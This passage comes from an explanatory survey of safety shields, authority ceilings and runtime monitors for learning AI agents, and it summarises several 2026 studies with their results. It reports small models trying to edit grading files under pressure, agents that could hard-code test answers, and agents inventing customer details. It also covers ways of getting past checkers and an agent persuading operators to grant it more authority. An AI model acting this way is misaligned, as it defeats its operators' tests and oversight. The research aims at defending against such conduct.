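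The agent starts with a violation budget, which is the probability of breaking the rule that it is still allowed. At each step, it chooses an action and assigns a budget to every state that might come next. Each state's budget must be at least as high as the risk the agent cannot avoid from that state. The shield accepts the choice if the average of the new budgets, weighted by the least favourable probabilities in the ranges, is no higher than the current budget. This keeps the overall probability of a violation within the initial budget.

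In the left-right example, the agent starts with a budget of 50% and must divide it before chance sends it either way:

| Budget on the left | Budget on the right | Average | What the agent may then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 50% | Take the risky action on the left only |
| 0% | 100% | 50% | Take the risky action on the right only |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Take the risky action half the time on either side |
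| 100% | 100% | 100% | Nothing, because the shield rejects this division |

Uncertainty about the environment reduces these options. If the probability of going left could be anywhere between 40% and 60%, a budget of 100% on the left and none on the right could average 60%. The shield rejects that division and allows at most 83% on the left when the right gets none. It still accepts an even division.

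Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is sound and, under certain conditions, optimal. This does not contradict the impossibility proof, because their shield receives more information. Heck and colleagues' shields receive the agent's past choices and its current proposal, but not what it would have done on the other side. In the robust method, dividing the budget commits the agent in advance on both sides.

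"Optimal" also does not mean "fully permissive". A fully permissive shield would never interfere with an acceptable agent or require anything more of it. The optimality theorem states that for every acceptable policy, some policy with suitable budget divisions earns about the same reward, but the agent still has to find those divisions. An existing agent that does not account for budgets gains nothing from the theorem, and a shield that guessed the divisions for it would face the original conflict.

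The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and the game Pacman, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With few samples, the ranges were sometimes too wide to build any shield that met the limit, as in a version of Pacman with slippery moves. Where a robust shield was possible, it met the limit but reduced the agent's reward. As the samples increased, the reward rose towards the level reached with a shield built from exact knowledge.

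A shield that treated its estimated probabilities as exact often earned high rewards with little data, but it frequently broke the limit at small and moderate sample sizes. This is good evidence that ignoring estimation error is dangerous. The measurements are weaker evidence that the robust shields are safe, because each evaluation used only 15 episodes. Even 15 successes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 18%, so confidence in a 5% limit has to come from the proof.

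### Recovering with a backup policy

Dividing a budget among many possible next states gives the agent a lot to learn. *RECREG* avoids this by training a separate backup policy only to avoid violations. The shield allows the main policy's action if switching to the backup policy immediately afterwards would keep the risk below that step's allowance. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The allowances for all steps must add up to no more than the total limit. A limit of 1% over 100 steps could give each step 0.01%, but the paper notes that equal shares are usually too cautious. It recommends deducting only the immediate risk of each action and carrying the rest of the budget forward.

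The paper compares this method with ProbShield, an earlier shield that divides risk among next states. Both had exact knowledge of the environment.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG return | RECREG safety | ProbShield return | ProbShield safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | −21.4 | 95.1% | −26.0 | 99.0% |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 1.00 | 100% | 0.93 | 97.8% |
| Grid world with bombs | 99% | 26.3 | 99.7% | 19.0 | 98.5% |
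| Small Pacman | 99% | 0.995 | 99.7% | 0.966 | 99.3% |

Each method fell slightly short of the required safety on one task, by about as much as sampling error would explain. RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield on all four tasks, even though ProbShield can in theory represent the best policy within the overall limit. That advantage helps little if the agent cannot find the policy in the available training time.

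Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, extend recovery to robots with continuous positions and speeds. The engineer supplies a simple backup controller and a set of states in which that controller can keep the robot indefinitely. The system learns how the robot moves using Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict a range of outcomes as well as an average. Before each action, the system predicts what would happen if the robot took that action and the backup controller then took over. It allows the action if the predicted ranges stay in the safe region and end inside the engineer's set. Safety depends on the backup controller, as in the Simplex architecture, but here the prediction comes from a learned model.

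The shielded agent had some violations early in training, before the motion model was accurate, but by the end it had none in any of ten environments. Safety also meant lower returns in some environments. In a task that required a cart to move at a set speed while balancing a pole, the shielded agent had a return of 31. An agent trained with a Lagrange multiplier reached 171 but broke the safety limit in 19% of episodes.

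The hardest test was a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables, which could earn points for staying upright and for hopping forwards. The shield overrode the learned policy at every step. This counted as perfect safety, but the robot earned only the 1,000 points for staying upright. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the result to the difficulty of verifying a large enough set of safe states for such a robot.

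### Updating the shield during learning

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues gathered their samples in a simulator, where a violation does no harm. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) study an agent that must gather data while it acts. The designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. After every 1,000 episodes, the system updates its estimates of these probabilities and computes a new shield.

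If the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action. The agent then never collects the data that might show the action to be safe. A shield that uses the lower figure allows the action, so the agent learns more but takes a greater risk. Brorholt and colleagues mainly used robust shields but let the agent ignore the shield and explore at random in 5% of steps. Agents in two of the five tasks missed better routes without this exception, but allowing it means the system has no firm guarantee of safety during training.

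One task rewarded the agent for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. The agent crashed in 99.2% of episodes after training without a shield, and in about 4% with the adaptive shield. A shield with exact information had a similar crash rate but more than twice the reward (19.9 against 8.3), so uncertainty mainly reduced performance.

These shields apply a local threshold and look only a fixed number of steps ahead. The lookahead had a large effect in the gravity task and in another where the agent chose between two roads, each 100 steps long:

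| Steps of lookahead | Unsafe episodes, gravity | Reward, gravity | Unsafe episodes, two roads | Reward, two roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.1% | 24.6 | 40.1% | 9.6 |
| 50 | 13.2% | 19.4 | 40.1% | 9.6 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.3 | 0% | 5.1 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.2 | 0% | 5.1 |

In an aircraft task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the shield was meant to keep the risk to at most 5%. Usually, no available action met that target, so the shield mostly allowed the actions closest to the safest one.

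### Choosing what the shield must model

Shields work on realistic problems only if the designer can leave most of the world out of the model. The Pacman map used by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues has 28 free cells, each of which may contain a coin, so the coins alone can be arranged in about 268 million ways. The coins affect the reward but not whether the ghost catches Pacman. The shield therefore tracks only the positions and directions of Pacman and the ghost, which takes 4,624 states.

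Even that model needs a lot of data. With four moves per state, sampling each move 20,000 times in every state takes about 370 million simulated steps. Theoretical guarantees can require far more. When RECREG has to learn the dynamics, its proof requires trying every action in every state a number of times that grows with the square of the ratio of the lookahead to the step's allowance. With ten steps of lookahead and an allowance of 0.01%, that is 10 billion tries of each action in each state. This is a worst-case figure. In experiments, RECREG usually met its safety target with far less data, but the proof does not cover those runs.

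Leaving out details can also remove the guarantee that a shield permits the best policy. The theorem for robust shields requires the simplified history to determine the full one. Pacman meets this condition because the route determines which coins remain. The theorem does not apply to one of the media-streaming tasks, because data packets arrive and leave at random and the shield does not track them, but the shield is still safe there.

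Leaving out a detail that affects safety is more serious. If the ghost moved faster once few coins were left, a model without coins would give wrong probabilities, and the agent could exceed its limit while following the shield exactly. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that every shield needs at least an approximate model of when an action is unsafe, and their guarantee no longer holds once the environment does something the model excludes. The repair agent's shield has only five states because it assumes that information leaves the company only through the mail server. If the tests can also contact an outside server, the shield will still let the agent run them after it has read a secret.

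## Keeping an agent's authority fixed while it learns

Shields and monitors give no protection if the agent can rewrite them or widen its own permissions. An agent has many opportunities to do so if it stores lessons, adds skills and receives new parameters during use. *Governed Individuation*, from July 2026, proposes an architecture in which an agent can keep learning but cannot raise its own authority ceiling.

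### The ceiling and its digest

The operator writes a file called the seed, which states the agent's purpose, its prohibitions and its authority ceiling. Everything that learning changes, including the model's parameters, memories and skills, stays outside this file. Each time the agent starts, the software runs the seed through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a digest. Finding a different file with the same digest is infeasible in practice, so an auditor can recompute the digest and confirm that the ceiling is the one the operator approved.

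*Governable Individuals*, by the same researchers, explains why the digest does not cover the model. A digest of the parameters would be out of date after the first update. Behavioural tests cannot reliably identify a model either. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, models from different companies, gave identical answers to 24 questions about safe conduct, so those questions would not have revealed a switch from one to the other. The digest of the seed stays the same whichever model is running, but a matching digest does not show that the software enforces the ceiling.

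Only an update to the seed can change the ceiling. The software accepts an unsigned update if the update only removes permissions. An update that adds any permission needs the operator's digital signature, even if it removes others. For example, the repair agent could give up its access to a package server on its own, but it would need a signature to exchange that access for the right to edit tests. The signature covers the current digest, both versions of the seed, the reason, the time and a number that works only once. The agent therefore cannot reuse an old signature or one issued for another agent.

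### Judging an action by its effect

Many systems grant permissions by the name of a tool or command, but a name can be misleading. An agent might label an edit "update value" when the edit changes a test. In *Governed Individuation*, a checker works out what the action would read or change, and the gate compares this effect with the ceiling, regardless of the label.

The ceiling contains a yes-or-no entry for each kind of effect:

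| Effect | Allowed by the ceiling | Source edit | Test edit labelled "update value" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes source code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changes a test | No | No | Yes |
| Reads a secret | No | No | No |
| Changes the access rules | No | No | No |

An action passes if it has no "yes" where the ceiling has "no", so the gate allows the source edit and refuses the test edit. The paper writes this condition as

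A(π, σ) ⊑ ℓ

where A(π, σ) is the checker's estimate of the effect of action π in situation σ, ℓ is the ceiling, and ⊑ means "has no more authority than". The checker may overestimate an effect, which leads to needless refusals. It is sound only if it never underestimates one.

The learned parts of the agent may propose actions, but they may not write to the seed, the signature records, the checker or the gate. New skills must also pass the gate. The agent may add a skill without a signature if the skill's effects stay below the ceiling, regardless of its quality, which an update gate would have to judge.

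### The bound on exceeding the ceiling

Under these rules, the paper proves that over a run with n checks

Pr(any executed action exceeds the ceiling) ≤ δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash

The first term is the probability that the checker underestimates at least one effect during the run. The second covers faults in the surrounding software that would let an action bypass the gate, and the third covers forgery of the digest. If the checker has at most a one in 100,000 chance of underestimating each effect, the first term is at most 1% for a run of 1,000 checks. If the other two terms total 0.1%, the bound is 1.1%.

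An executed action can exceed the ceiling only if at least one of these three failures occurs, so the probability of exceeding it is at most the sum of their probabilities. The bound does not depend on the quality of what the agent has learned. An agent that has learned something completely wrong may propose more forbidden actions, but the gate will block them unless one of the three failures occurs.

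Learning can still make the checker's errors more common. An agent that has found a kind of action the checker misjudges may propose it repeatedly, so an error rate measured on ordinary actions would be too low. The operator's value for the first term must therefore hold for any sequence of actions the agent might choose.

### Why "read secret, then send" needs its own entry

Suppose the repair agent must read a password to run the tests and must also send reports outside the company. The ceiling has to allow both, but the company wants to stop the agent from sending the password.

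| | Reads a secret | Sends outside | Sends secret data outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reading the password | Yes | No | No |
| Sending a report | No | Yes | No |
| Both actions, entries merged | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reading the password, then sending it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Merging the entries of two permitted actions can never produce a "yes" that neither action had, so a gate that only merged entries would allow the agent to read the password and then send it. The last column is a separate entry for the combined effect, and the checker must put "yes" there whenever secret data might reach the outside.

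Schneider's security automaton stops all sending after the agent reads a secret. The separate entry can still let the agent send a report if the checker can establish that no secret data went into it. Otherwise, the checker must block the report, as the automaton would.

A second theorem extends the guarantee to a growing library of skills. If the checker is sound for each basic skill and accounts for every interaction between skills, no combination that passes the gate can exceed the ceiling. The theorem assumes the gate checks the combination as a single program. If the agent reads the password in one action and sends it in another, the checker also needs a record of the first action. The paper's coding experiments do not test an entry for such flows, because their ceiling forbids reading secrets altogether.

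### What the experiments found

The researchers gave two small language models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, faulty programs to repair and repeatedly told them that the programs were still failing. Without a gate, Mistral tried to change the grading files in 27% of runs and Qwen did in 31%. The models rarely or never did this on tasks they could solve honestly, but did it in all 12 runs on each model's hardest type of task. None of these attempts produced a passing result.

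No forbidden action took effect with the gate, as the design guarantees if the checker classifies actions correctly. The gate did not prevent honest repairs. On one type of task, Qwen succeeded in all 12 runs with the gate and in 9 of 12 without it. On each model's hardest type of task, no run succeeded with or without the gate.

The researchers also measured how often stronger checkers let forbidden actions through. They made 32 deliberate attempts to get past each one.

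| What the checker examines | False-allow rate |
|---|---|
| The action's name or stated purpose | 75% |
| Text in the action | 50% |
| The target, worked out before the action runs | 25% |
| What the action touches while it runs | 0% |

The results support judging actions by their effects, but are weak evidence that the best checker is sound. The 32 attempts applied the same eight techniques to four kinds of target, and the researchers built the last checker after some of those techniques had defeated earlier checkers. Even blocking 32 independent attempts would be consistent with a false-allow rate of up to 9%. Effects were also fairly easy to trace in this structured setting because the agent acts by editing files.

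### A failed prediction about learned rules

The researchers hoped that an agent could learn the purpose behind the refusals it received. They showed each of three small models a record of its refused actions and asked it to write a general rule, which it then consulted in unfamiliar cases. Forbidden proposals fell from 34% to 0% for Mistral, from 43% to 26% for Qwen and from 55% to 43% for Phi-3.5-mini. With only seven test tasks per model, none of these differences was statistically significant.

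Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that these rules would work better than rules written from scrambled records, which paired each refusal with the wrong reason. Instead, the rules from scrambled records worked equally well with Mistral and better with the other two models.

Another test included permitted actions that resembled forbidden ones, such as reading a public configuration file instead of a secret. Mistral's rule reduced violations from 86% to 11%, but it also made the model avoid 26% of the permitted actions. A plain instruction to be careful didn't make it avoid any of them. Mistral had apparently become more cautious in general without learning to tell the permitted actions from the forbidden ones.

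GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never made a forbidden choice or avoided a permitted action in this test, with or without a learned rule. The small models' rates are therefore weak evidence of how often current models would try to edit their tests. The argument for the gate is that an operator cannot rely on a model that behaves well in one test to behave well in harder or hostile conditions.

### When the evidence behind a permission lapses

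A fixed ceiling may still be too high for an agent that has changed. Suppose the repair company tested its agent and then allowed it to release repairs without review. If the company later retrains the model, the ceiling stays the same, but the tests covered the old version. Shajari addresses this with assurance-conditioned authorisation, in which an agent's current permissions depend on current evidence and can never exceed the ceiling.

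The method checks separately whether evidence is valid, meaning it is genuine and has not expired, and whether it is applicable, meaning the conditions it assumed still hold. The old test report remains valid after retraining but no longer applies to the new model. The system then determines which claims about the agent still have support, and the operator's policy sets the agent's permissions based on those claims.

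Shajari describes three ways to respond when an agent has learned something relevant:

- Reduce important permissions until the new version passes fresh tests.
- Keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies.
- Keep all the permissions if the original tests explicitly covered this kind of learning.

The repair company might let the retrained agent keep editing a private copy of the code but require an engineer to approve each release. If the agent passed a new evaluation, it would get its old permission back, and the ceiling would not need to change.

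The prototype, built for simulated trading, shows how an agent's permissions can shrink and recover. The owner set a maximum of $30,000 per order, and in normal markets the policy let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000. When the market entered conditions that the evaluation had not covered, the limit fell to $1,000, and the agent could only propose orders for simulated trading. It regained its earlier permissions when the market returned to normal. Under a more risk-tolerant policy, the agent could still place live orders of up to $5,000 on the same evidence, so an agent's permissions depend on the policy as well as the evidence.

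### Following the queued trade

Shajari's system uses a counter called the authority epoch to catch outdated approvals, such as one for an order still in the queue when the agent's permissions shrink. The counter advances whenever the agent's effective authority changes, and the system labels each approval with the current epoch when issuing it.

Suppose the agent receives approval for an $8,000 order in epoch 41, and the order goes into a queue. The market then becomes unusually volatile, the limit falls to $1,000, and the epoch advances to 42. Before sending the order, the worker process compares the approval's epoch with the current one, finds that they differ and refuses. The order needs a new approval, which the current limit would not allow. A $500 order from epoch 41 would also need a new approval, because the change might have affected permissions other than the size limit.

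An outdated order can still go through if the epoch advances after the comparison but before the broker accepts the order. To prevent this, the broker would have to check the epoch as part of accepting the order. An outdated order can also go through if the system fails to detect that conditions have changed, because the epoch then doesn't advance.

In one test, the prototype's gateway received an outdated order directly, without a queue, and rejected it before it reached a simulated broker. Another test replaced the agent's model and confirmed that the agent's permissions shrank. The results show that the basic mechanism works in one program, but no test involved an agent that learned during use, which is the most important case for a learning system.

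### Tracing what commands actually do

Agents that run shell commands are harder to check than agents that edit files through a fixed interface, because one command can start a program that does almost anything. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records its requests to the operating system, and infers its effects from this record. It keeps the changes and forwards any network requests only if every effect complies with the policy.

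Tether also attaches a sensitivity label to each file. Suppose the repair agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential list into the report file and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the copy made the report confidential. This is a working version of the separate entry for secret data. To avoid missing a flow, Tether assumes that any program that reads one file and then writes another has transferred data from the first to the second.

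Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews commands.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default settings | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

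The comparison favours Tether because it includes only runs whose effects Tether can model, and because the researchers refined the policy by trying it on benchmark runs. Even a low false-alarm rate can be a nuisance when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, a 4.7% rate means about 47 false alarms for each real attack.

Other rules concern the order of steps, such as a requirement to validate a file before another tool uses it. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) translates the written instructions for an agent's tools into such rules. Before each tool call, its monitor checks the whole run so far. On 152 labelled runs, the monitor detected 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct.

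Translating the rules can introduce errors before the monitor starts. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), cites a benchmark in which only 25% to 34% of translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The benchmark did not test VIGIL, but its results suggest that people should review translated rules before relying on them.

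### What enforcement does to task success

Replaying recorded runs cannot show how an agent would respond to a refusal. Studies that let the agent continue have produced very different results:

| Study | Type of check | Model or setting | Tasks completed without the check | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Fixed rules | GPT-4o-mini, airline | 29.6% | 42.0% |
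| Reddy and colleagues | Fixed rules | GPT-5.2, airline | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Sah and colleagues | Language model | GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| Wang, Poskitt and colleagues | Predicted risk | Household agents | Baseline | 80.4% of baseline |

The improvements in the first two rows come from Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026). *Reason Less, Verify More* studied a simulated airline service desk. The agent's tools would carry out a cancellation even when the airline's policy forbade it. A forbidden cancellation left the database in the wrong state, so the agent failed the task without receiving an error message. Four simple gates checked each proposed change against the database, and when a gate refused a change, the agent could correct its plan.

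The gain for GPT-4o-mini was almost identical in a second, larger set of runs, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat the GPT-5.2 experiment. One gate, which checked cancellations, produced nearly all the benefit for GPT-4o-mini. It was correct all 161 times it intervened, but another gate was correct only 5% of the time. The gates helped little in settings where the tools already refused forbidden requests. If a gate crashed, the software allowed the action, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

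The result in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) looks much worse. The checker intercepted up to 94% of forbidden proposals, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. The checks also increased token use by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8. Dantas and colleagues treat this as the most consequential result in their survey but note that it comes from a single study.

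In the retail tests with GPT-OSS-20B, 0.6% of runs with the checker completed their task safely and none without it did, so the low rate of safe success is not evidence that blocking made the agents less useful. The checker was the same language model as the agent, and nearly every successful run it supervised still contained a violation. The software let a proposal through after three refusals, but this happened in only 28 runs in the whole study, so the checker must have approved most of these violations. Many of them involved customer details that the agent had made up, which Sah and colleagues propose to catch with a fixed rule that traces each detail to its source.

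The system in the last row intervenes before a violation is imminent. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses records of past runs to estimate how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state from its present one. When the estimated risk was too high, the monitor prompted household agents to reconsider. This reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agents still completed about four-fifths as many tasks as before. Halting the agents instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but they completed fewer tasks than when prompted. The estimates are based on the agent's past behaviour, so an agent that keeps learning would need new ones.

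These studies used different tasks and definitions of success, so the table does not rank the methods. It shows that a gate can raise task success when its warnings are accurate and the agent can still correct the mistakes. Dantas and colleagues found no approach that was sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the meaning of its rules without also reducing task success. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims.

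### Harm from permitted actions

An authority ceiling limits the kinds of effect an agent may have, but a permitted kind of effect can still be harmful. In *Governed Individuation*, the checker classifies any change to ordinary source code as a code fix. The repair agent could therefore write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The tests would pass without any change to the test files, but the bug would remain.

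Sistla and colleagues found the same problem in their benchmarks. Among the other runs they could replay, 28% in one benchmark and 22% in the other could be judged only by reading what the agent had written. An operator could use a language model to look for such harm, but its errors would then be part of the system's overall risk.

The underlying guarantee also requires a sound checker, and none exists for agents that may run arbitrary programs. Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can examine the code of every program and correctly predict whether it will have a given effect. *Governable Individuals* therefore recommends limiting an agent to structured actions whose effects software can trace.

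Monitoring a program as it runs avoids the need to predict its behaviour, but the monitor must cover every way the program can act. Tether blocks some methods of moving data because it cannot trace them, and it does not fully model databases or programs that keep running in the background. Like any monitor that holds actions back, it is also of limited use when an action needs a real response from outside.

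### Mistakes in the boundary and its approval

A matching digest and a working gate do not help if the boundary is wrong, as when an engineer leaves a test folder unprotected. If the boundary is too narrow, the agent cannot do its job without repeatedly asking for more authority.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes cases in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A ceiling that permitted attacks on "test systems" would have offered little protection if the checker had used the same mistaken description. An independent block on outside connections could have worked despite that mistake.

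Operators can also approve changes too readily. *Governable Individuals* warns that operators may start signing out of habit if requests arrive too often. It suggests lighter approval for routine changes within limits the operator has already set, and full approval for new kinds of authority. The mathematical guarantee rules out forged signatures, but a genuine signature still counts if the operator misunderstood the request. An agent that learns to write persuasive requests could therefore gain authority without breaking any rule of the architecture.
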